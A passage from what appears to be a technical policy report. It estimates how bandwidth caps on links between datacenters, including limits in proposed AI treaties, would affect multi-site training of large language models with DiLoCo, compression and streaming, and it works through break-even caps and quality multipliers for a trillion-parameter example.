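| 1× | 405 billion | 26 s | 0.25 Tbit/s | 10 steps | 33,000 |
| 10× | 1.3 trillion | 11.6 s | 1.8 Tbit/s | 71 steps | 10,500 |
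| 100× | 4.1 trillion | 5.2 s | 12.5 Tbit/s | 500 steps | 3,300 |

Under a 25 Gbit/s cap, the sites training the largest model would have to run independently for 500 steps, or 43 minutes, between exchanges.

### How the assumptions change the result

The exponent depends mostly on the batch. If the batch grows with the number of tokens to the power p, and the run takes t times as long, the link speed grows by

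$$\frac{C^{\,1-p/2}}{t}$$

where C is now the factor by which compute grows. With the square root that Epoch AI uses for its 10-gigawatt design (p = 0.5), ten times the compute needs a link 5.6 times as fast. For 100 times the compute, the factor is 32 instead of 50. If the batch could not grow at all, the link speed would have to grow as fast as compute.

The token budget matters less. A developer who uses ten times the compute to train a model of the same size on more data needs a link about five times as fast. The gradient stays the same size, but the faster cluster completes each step in less time.

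Two other changes would make the required link speed grow faster than Epoch AI's rule implies. Adding sites instead of enlarging existing ones would raise the factor 2(M − 1)/M from 1 at two sites to 1.9 at 20. Building sparser mixtures of experts would enlarge the gradient without increasing the computation per token. Llama 4 Behemoth has about 7 parameters for every active one, while DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, has about 18. Moving from Behemoth's ratio to DeepSeek-V3's would multiply the required link speed by 2.6.

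### What could offset the growth

If compute grows fivefold a year, the link speed needed at a given interval almost quadruples every year, by the n<sup>1.7</sup> rule. A developer under a fixed cap can respond in several ways.

The first is to synchronize less often, which may harm large models less than small ones, although experiments have given conflicting results. To cancel the effect completely, a model with ten times the parameters would have to tolerate an interval between synchronizations 50 times as long. No experiment has found an improvement close to that large.

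The outlook is better if what matters is the total number of exchanges in a run, and not the number of steps between them. At full overlap, that total is simply the length of the run divided by the time one exchange takes:

$$\text{exchanges} = \frac{\text{run time}\times B}{\frac{2(M-1)}{M}\,N\,b}$$

The formula for the total number of exchanges includes neither batch size nor chip speed. Under a fixed cap, the total is inversely proportional to model size, so ten times the compute reduces it by a factor of only 3.2. The 100-fold run in the table would still have 3,300 exchanges, far more than the 226 in Horoi and colleagues' small test at H = 30. It is still unknown which of the two measures predicts the quality penalty, and the answer greatly affects how soon a fixed cap would begin to hurt quality.

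Compression also helps, but each improvement is a one-time gain. Going from 16 bits to four offsets about one year of growth at the current rate. SparseLoCo's 60-fold saving for two sites would offset about three years, if it held at long intervals. Further gains get harder because messages can shrink only so far before they lose information needed for training.

Developers could also keep step times long. Doubling the length of the run halves the bandwidth it needs, but fully offsetting a tenfold increase in compute this way would stretch a 100-day run to about 700 days. Larger batches have a similar effect without the delay, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* notes that convergence limits batch size. To fully offset ten times the compute, the batch would have to grow tenfold, because step time would then grow in proportion to the model and cancel the effect of the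 larger gradient. The critical batch size, however, grows only 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold.

Part of the growth in compute goes into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which need much less bandwidth than pretraining. If pretraining compute grows more slowly than total compute, the link speed needed for pretraining also grows more slowly.

### What links between sites can carry today

Physical links are far faster than any of the caps considered so far. The MAREA cable across the Atlantic has a total capacity of 200 Tbit/s. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, one pair of optical fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, or 51.2 Tbit/s. Training the 405-billion-parameter model with an exchange at every step would use about 0.5% of that pair's capacity, and a 25 Gbit/s cap is about 0.05% of it.

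The equipment inside a site is not an obstacle either. Epoch AI calculates that the network ports in a 300-megawatt site with about 1,530 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a total capacity of 44 Pbit/s, although the site needs many of those ports for internal traffic.

Operators deliberately provide less than that between sites. Scazzariello and colleagues cite a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 at Meta, so the machines on one side of a connection could together send 4.5 times as much data as it can carry. Google's network can join 134,000 of its newest training chips in one datacenter, with up to 47 Pbit/s between the two halves, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. Carrying that much between two sites would take more than 900 fiber pairs. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google can also combine over a million of these chips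 across several datacenters in one training cluster. The speed of the links between those datacenters is not public.

A cap set near the capacity of today's long-distance links would therefore restrict very little. Under the n<sup>1.7</sup> rule, a run would need about 530 times the compute of the 405-billion-parameter example to fill one fiber pair. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run, which trains a sparse model, would need about 230 Tbit/s, or five fiber pairs.

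### Whether a fixed cap tightens or loosens

A fixed bandwidth cap becomes more restrictive every year for a developer who wants to stay at the frontier. Transformer reported in March 2025 that the communication problem gets harder each year as models grow. With fivefold growth in compute, the interval between exchanges has to become almost four times as long each year, or the number of exchanges falls by a factor of 2.2. Better compression can delay this for a few years.

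For a training run of fixed size, the same bandwidth cap becomes less restrictive over time. Faster chips don't raise the link speed the run needs, because the model doesn't grow and the developer can use fewer chips to keep the same step time. Better compression and training methods lower it. At the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, a model has about 91 billion parameters, and two sites with a 25 Gbit/s link could exchange 16-bit updates every 58 seconds. In a 100-day run with batches of 4 million tokens, that is about every three steps. Four-bit updates would allow an exchange at every step.

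Faster chips might let such a run fit into one site, where a link cap has no effect. Whether they could depends on how a treaty limits the size of sites. If it limits electric power or the number of chips, the computing power allowed at each site would grow every year as chips improve. MIRI's draft avoids this by measuring clusters in H100 equivalents.

A fixed bandwidth cap becomes less restrictive fastest for a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. Each halving of that compute lowers the link speed needed by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI expects gains in algorithms and hardware to keep decentralized runs from trailing far behind the frontier. A government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach would therefore have to lower the cap over time, even though an unchanged cap would hold back frontier runs more each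 year.

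## Finding the link cap at which another site stops paying

A multi-site run can waste half of its compute and still be worthwhile. Ten sites with an effective-compute multiplier of 0.5 train as good a model as five sites' worth of chips in one place, which is five times as many as one site has. The break-even cap is the link cap below which adding a site no longer improves the model a developer can train.

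### The break-even condition

Take as the unit the compute that one site could supply alone in the same time. With M equal sites, utilization U and quality multiplier q, a joint run is worth

$$G(M) = M\,U\,q$$

single-site runs. Adding a site pays as long as G rises. An eleventh site adds 10% to the nominal compute of ten, so it pays unless U × q falls by more than 9%.

Joint training also has to beat the best alternative. The simplest one is to train at one site for longer. If G is 3, a single site needs 270 days to match a 90-day joint run, and a developer in no hurry might accept that. The sites could also train separate models from the same starting point and average them once at the end. That needs almost no bandwidth, but the replicas would drift apart for the whole run, and the merged model could easily be worse than the best of the separate ones. A more useful alternative is to let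 the other sites generate data for reinforcement learning, which needs much less bandwidth than pretraining. If the best alternative is worth A single-site runs, joint training pays only if

$$M\,U\,q > A$$

where A is at least 1.

Without a cap on the links, bandwidth hardly affects whether to add another site. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, splitting the training run over 23 sites lengthens it by at most 5%, so every site is worth including. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there, partly because future training methods might need faster communication than separate sites can provide.

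### A trillion-parameter run at ten sites

Suppose ten equal sites train a dense model with one trillion parameters for 90 days, taking 10 seconds per step. With 20 tokens per parameter, the run takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It has 777,600 steps, each with a batch of about 26 million tokens. If H100 chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed, each site needs about 3,900 of them.

To average 16-bit gradients at every step, each site has to send 1.8 × 16 = 28.8 Tbit every 10 seconds, which requires a link of about 3 Tbit/s. Under a lower cap, the chips wait for the exchange to finish. One site alone would need 100 seconds to process the same batch, so with full overlap, ten sites are faster only if an exchange takes less than 100 seconds. The break-even cap for ordinary data-parallel training at ten sites is therefore 28.8 Tbit / 100 s = 288 Gbit/s.

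Beating a single site doesn't mean that all ten are worth using. This is the same run with a cap of 500 Gbit/s:

| Sites | Computation per step | Exchange | Time per step | Worth in single-site runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | – | 100 s | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50 s | 32 s | 50 s | 2.0 |
| 3 | 33 s | 43 s | 43 s | 2.3 |
| 4 | 25 s | 48 s | 48 s | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 s | 58 s | 58 s | 1.7 |

Training is faster with ten sites than with one, but faster still with three. Once chips sit idle while data crosses the link, adding another site increases traffic without speeding up training.

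### How often the sites could exchange updates

DiLoCo moves the break-even cap much lower. With four-bit outer gradients, each site sends 7.2 Tbit per exchange, and the chips stay busy if the exchange runs behind computation:

| Link cap | One exchange | Shortest interval | Exchanges in 90 days | Controlled tests at this interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 72 s | 7 steps | 108,000 | well covered |
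| 10 Gbit/s | 12 min | 72 steps | 10,800 | up to 2.4 billion parameters |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours | 720 steps | 1,080 | up to 1.5 billion parameters, with conflicting results |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | 20 hours | 7,200 steps | 108 | none |

At a cap of 0.36 Gbit/s, the sites in this example synchronize every 2,000 steps, the longest interval tested. Even the well-studied intervals were tested only on models at least 60 times smaller than this one.

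Stronger compression wouldn't help much at the lower caps. If SparseLoCo has to send a quarter of all entries, as it did at 250 steps, ten sites would move more data than they would with four-bit rounding, because each site receives nine messages.

### Low, middle and high multipliers

The multiplier depends on two unknowns: how much the penalty for using ten replicas shrinks in a model this large, and whether quality depends on the number of steps between exchanges or on the total number of exchanges in the run.

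The high estimate assumes the favorable answer to both questions. If the loss penalty keeps falling with the cube root of model size, ten replicas need about 9% more compute at a trillion parameters, and four-bit rounding adds 2%, giving a multiplier of 0.90. If only the number of exchanges matters, the multiplier stays at 0.90 down to 1 Gbit/s, where the run makes 1,080 exchanges, almost five times as many as Horoi and colleagues' small model made at H = 30. At 0.1 Gbit/s the run makes 108 exchanges, close to the number in their H = 60 run, which needed about 5% more compute.

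The low estimate assumes that the compute penalty stops shrinking once models reach 2.4 billion parameters, where eight replicas needed 1.36 times as much compute as one. Ten replicas would need about 1.45 times as much, so the multiplier starts at 0.68. The estimate also assumes that adding steps between exchanges does as much damage as it did in small tests. Up to 100 steps, it follows Horoi and colleagues' measurements. Beyond that, it follows the worst result, from *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, in which going from 100 to 500 steps raised the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.18. That is equivalent to losing a factor of 3.3 in compute, and the estimate applies the same factor to every further fivefold increase in the interval.

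The middle estimate is the geometric mean of the other two:

| Link cap | Low | Middle | High | Ten sites are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Tbit/s, every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 6.8 to 9.0 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 6.2 to 9.0 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.3 to 9.0 |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.2 to 8.6 |

With links capped at 10 Gbit/s, a developer with ten sites still gets more than six sites' worth of training, even under the least favorable assumptions. The cap would have to be much lower to make the other nine sites useless. Lowering it from 100 to 10 Gbit/s reduces effective compute by at most about a tenth.

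At 1 Gbit/s, the highest estimate is seven times the lowest. The low estimate probably overstates the damage, because it comes from a short test. The high estimate is just as unproven, because no long run with a matched control has shown that a large model tolerates 720 steps.

If the alternative is a single site, the break-even cap is about 0.7 Gbit/s under the low estimate and about 50 Mbit/s under the middle one. The high estimate gives no usable figure because it reaches break-even only when the whole run has one or two exchanges. If the other nine sites could do something else worth as much as a second site of pretraining, A would be 2, and the break-even cap would rise to about 1.7 Gbit/s under the low estimate and 0.2 Gbit/s under the middle one.

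All of these figures assume that the developer keeps the chips busy and accepts the long interval between exchanges. Exchanging five times as often would leave the chips computing only a fifth of the time. Even in the low case, the more frequent exchanges would improve the multiplier by a factor of at most 3.3, which is too little to make up for the lost computing time, so the longer interval is still better.

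### When more sites make the model worse

At short intervals, the number of replicas can set the limit before the link does. The table below gives G at H = 30, calculated by converting the losses in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* into effective compute. The first two columns compare AdamW with its own data-parallel run. The third compares the better of SOAP and SPlus with SOAP, the best optimizer at a single site.

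| Replicas | AdamW, 178 million parameters | AdamW, 512 million | SOAP or SPlus, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 32 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| 64 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| 96 | not run | 9.4 | 43.2 |

With AdamW, effective compute peaks at around 32 replicas in the smaller model and between 32 and 64 in the larger one. Beyond the peak, switching sites off would produce a better model. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* found no such peak with the better optimizers, although 96 replicas gave less than 48 times the effective compute of a single site. These runs divided a fixed amount of compute, whereas a new site adds compute and allows a larger model, which can use more replicas efficiently. The table therefore somewhat understates the benefit of adding sites.

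A short calculation shows where to expect the peak. Let k be the factor by which compute has to grow to make up for using M replicas, and suppose that its logarithm grows as a power of M:

$$G(M) = \frac{M}{k}, \qquad \ln k = c\,M^{p}$$

G stops rising when

$$\ln k = \frac{1}{p}$$

In Horoi and colleagues' experiments, each doubling beyond eight replicas multiplied the loss penalty by 1.5 to 1.8, so p is between 0.58 and 0.85. Adding another site therefore stops helping once the compute penalty reaches about 3.3-fold to 5.5-fold. For the smaller model, AdamW's penalty at that point was 4.1-fold. In the ten-site example, that point is between 40 and 140 sites under the low estimate of 1.45 at H = 30, and above 200 sites under the high estimate. The number of replicas therefore doesn't limit a developer with ten large datacenters.

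Under a tight cap, two sites can do worse than one even when ten do better. Two sites need a multiplier above 0.5 to beat one, while ten need only 0.1. At 1 Gbit/s, two sites have to wait 400 steps between exchanges, not much less than the 720 for ten. If long intervals do as much damage with two replicas as with eight, then in the low case two sites would be worth 0.6 of a single site and ten would be worth 1.3. The real difference is probably smaller, because in one small test a longer interval did less damage with two replicas than with four.

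### Changing the model, the step time and the number of sites

This table changes one feature of the example at a time, with a cap of 10 Gbit/s and four-bit updates:

| Change | Shortest interval | Exchanges in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 steps | 10,800 |
| 405 billion parameters | 29 steps | 26,700 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 360 steps | 2,160 |
| 5-second steps | 144 steps | 10,800 |
| 30-second steps | 24 steps | 10,800 |
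| 2 sites | 40 steps | 19,400 |
| 20 sites | 76 steps | 10,200 |
| 100 sites | 79 steps | 9,800 |

Model size matters most. At the same step time, a model five times as large under a 10 Gbit/s cap needs the same interval as the original model under a 2 Gbit/s cap. Keeping the step time at 10 seconds requires five times the total chip speed. With the original chips, each step would take 50 seconds and the interval would stay at 72 steps, but the same number of steps would take five times as long.

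Step time changes the interval between exchanges, measured in steps, but not the number of exchanges. Faster chips therefore reduce quality only if quality depends on that interval.

After the first few sites, adding more has little effect on traffic. Going from ten sites to 100 lengthens the interval by only 10% if the step time stays the same. A link cap therefore mostly determines whether splitting the run is worthwhile, and doesn't stop a developer from adding sites one by one.

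### Peak caps and volume caps

A government could limit either a link's speed at any moment or the total data it carries over a longer period. A link that runs at 10 Gbit/s all day carries 864 Tbit, so a speed limit of 10 Gbit/s and a daily limit of 864 Tbit would be equivalent if the developer used the link constantly.

For basic DiLoCo, a peak cap and an equivalent daily volume cap have very different effects. With an interval of 72 steps, each site computes for 12 minutes and then sends 7.2 Tbit. Under a 10 Gbit/s peak cap, the exchange takes another 12 minutes, so the chips are busy half of the time. Under a daily volume cap of 864 Tbit, the developer could install a 1 Tbit/s link and finish each exchange in 7.2 seconds, which would keep the chips busy 99% of the time.

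Streaming removes almost all of this difference, because the traffic becomes a steady 10 Gbit/s and fits under either cap. Streaming doesn't change the total traffic, as Charles and colleagues point out, so a volume cap requires the same interval with or without it. Once the developer streams, a peak cap requires that interval too. Fragments of equal size make the flow steadier still. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* creates them by sorting individual weight matrices into groups instead of dividing the model into whole layers.

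A lower cap requires smaller fragments. To send each one within the recommended five steps, the developer would need 144 fragments at 1 Gbit/s and 1,440 at 0.1 Gbit/s, compared with 24 in Google's runs. Charles and colleagues note that overlapping communication changes the algorithm, so its effect at larger scales needs separate tests.

A volume cap is still slightly more flexible. A site that rejoins after a failure has to download about 48 Tbit of parameters and optimizer state. At 10 Gbit/s this takes 80 minutes if nothing else uses the link. Under a daily volume cap, the download can run as fast as the equipment allows and uses less than 6% of the allowance. A cap on volume over the whole run would also let the developer schedule fewer exchanges late in training, when replicas can work alone for longer, and more exchanges earlier.

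### Proposed limits

The highest proposed number is more than 30,000 times the lowest. The 25 Gbit/s threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to the total bandwidth between separate servers, so ten sites that shared it equally would have 2.5 Gbit/s each. Staying below the threshold would not make joint training legal, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together, whatever their connection speed.

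Other proposals set lower limits between the racks or servers of a cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests 0.8 Gbit/s between racks, or 0.8 Mbit/s for a stricter version. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 to 10 Mbit/s between servers. If the same numbers applied to the links between the ten sites, they would have these effects:

| Proposal | Level | One exchange | Exchanges in 90 days |
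|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 25 Gbit/s in total | 48 minutes | 2,700 |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | 0.8 Gbit/s | 2.5 hours | 864 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, upper end | 10 Mbit/s | 8.3 days | 11 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, lower end | 1 Mbit/s | 83 days | 1 |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, stricter version | 0.8 Mbit/s | 104 days | 0 |

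At 0.8 Gbit/s, ten sites are close to break-even in the low case and far above it in the high case. At 10 Mbit/s, one exchange takes more than a week, and the replicas train independently for 72,000 steps between exchanges, 36 times the longest interval tested. At 1 Mbit/s, the run has time for only one exchange, so it amounts to training separate models and merging them near the end.

A limit between servers is much stricter than the same limit between sites, because it also slows the network inside each site. A trillion parameters and their optimizer state take about 6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a replica needs at least 75 chips, or ten servers with eight chips each. Those servers would have to send intermediate results over the capped links at every training step. The break-even caps calculated here apply only to links between sites.

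### Why forecasts disagree

In December 2025, an Epoch AI author was optimistic that bandwidth would not limit the scale of decentralized training anytime soon. The author argued that developers have many ways to reduce traffic that they had not yet combined at scale, and that they can make up for lower quality by training longer or with more chips.

Ege Erdil, quoted in Transformer in March 2025, thought frontier training over a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable, but that several small datacenters might work. Kryś and colleagues left open how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier.

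These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different links. Epoch AI's author discussed internet connections of about 60 Mbit/s, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose 1 to 10 Mbit/s, which is 6 to 60 times lower. Optimism about internet training is therefore not evidence that a frontier run could succeed at their proposed level. Ten well-connected datacenters are also close to the case that Erdil considered possible.

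The main disagreement is about links of roughly 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s. At 60 Mbit/s, the ten sites in the example would exchange updates every 33 hours, or 12,000 steps, and 65 times in total. By the same method as before, together they would be worth between 0.2 and almost 8 single sites. Epoch AI's optimism is right if quality depends on the number of exchanges, but wrong for a model of this size if quality depends on the number of steps between exchanges.

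Forecasts for thousands of small sites also depend on how the penalty grows. Epoch AI's naive estimate of a sixfold penalty at 10,000 nodes would make them equivalent to about 1,700 single nodes, and under the formula behind that estimate, adding nodes always helps. The AdamW results with 64 and 96 replicas contradict that formula, at least for small models. SOAP and SPlus raise the point at which adding replicas stops helping to above 96, but it is unknown whether they would raise it to 10,000.
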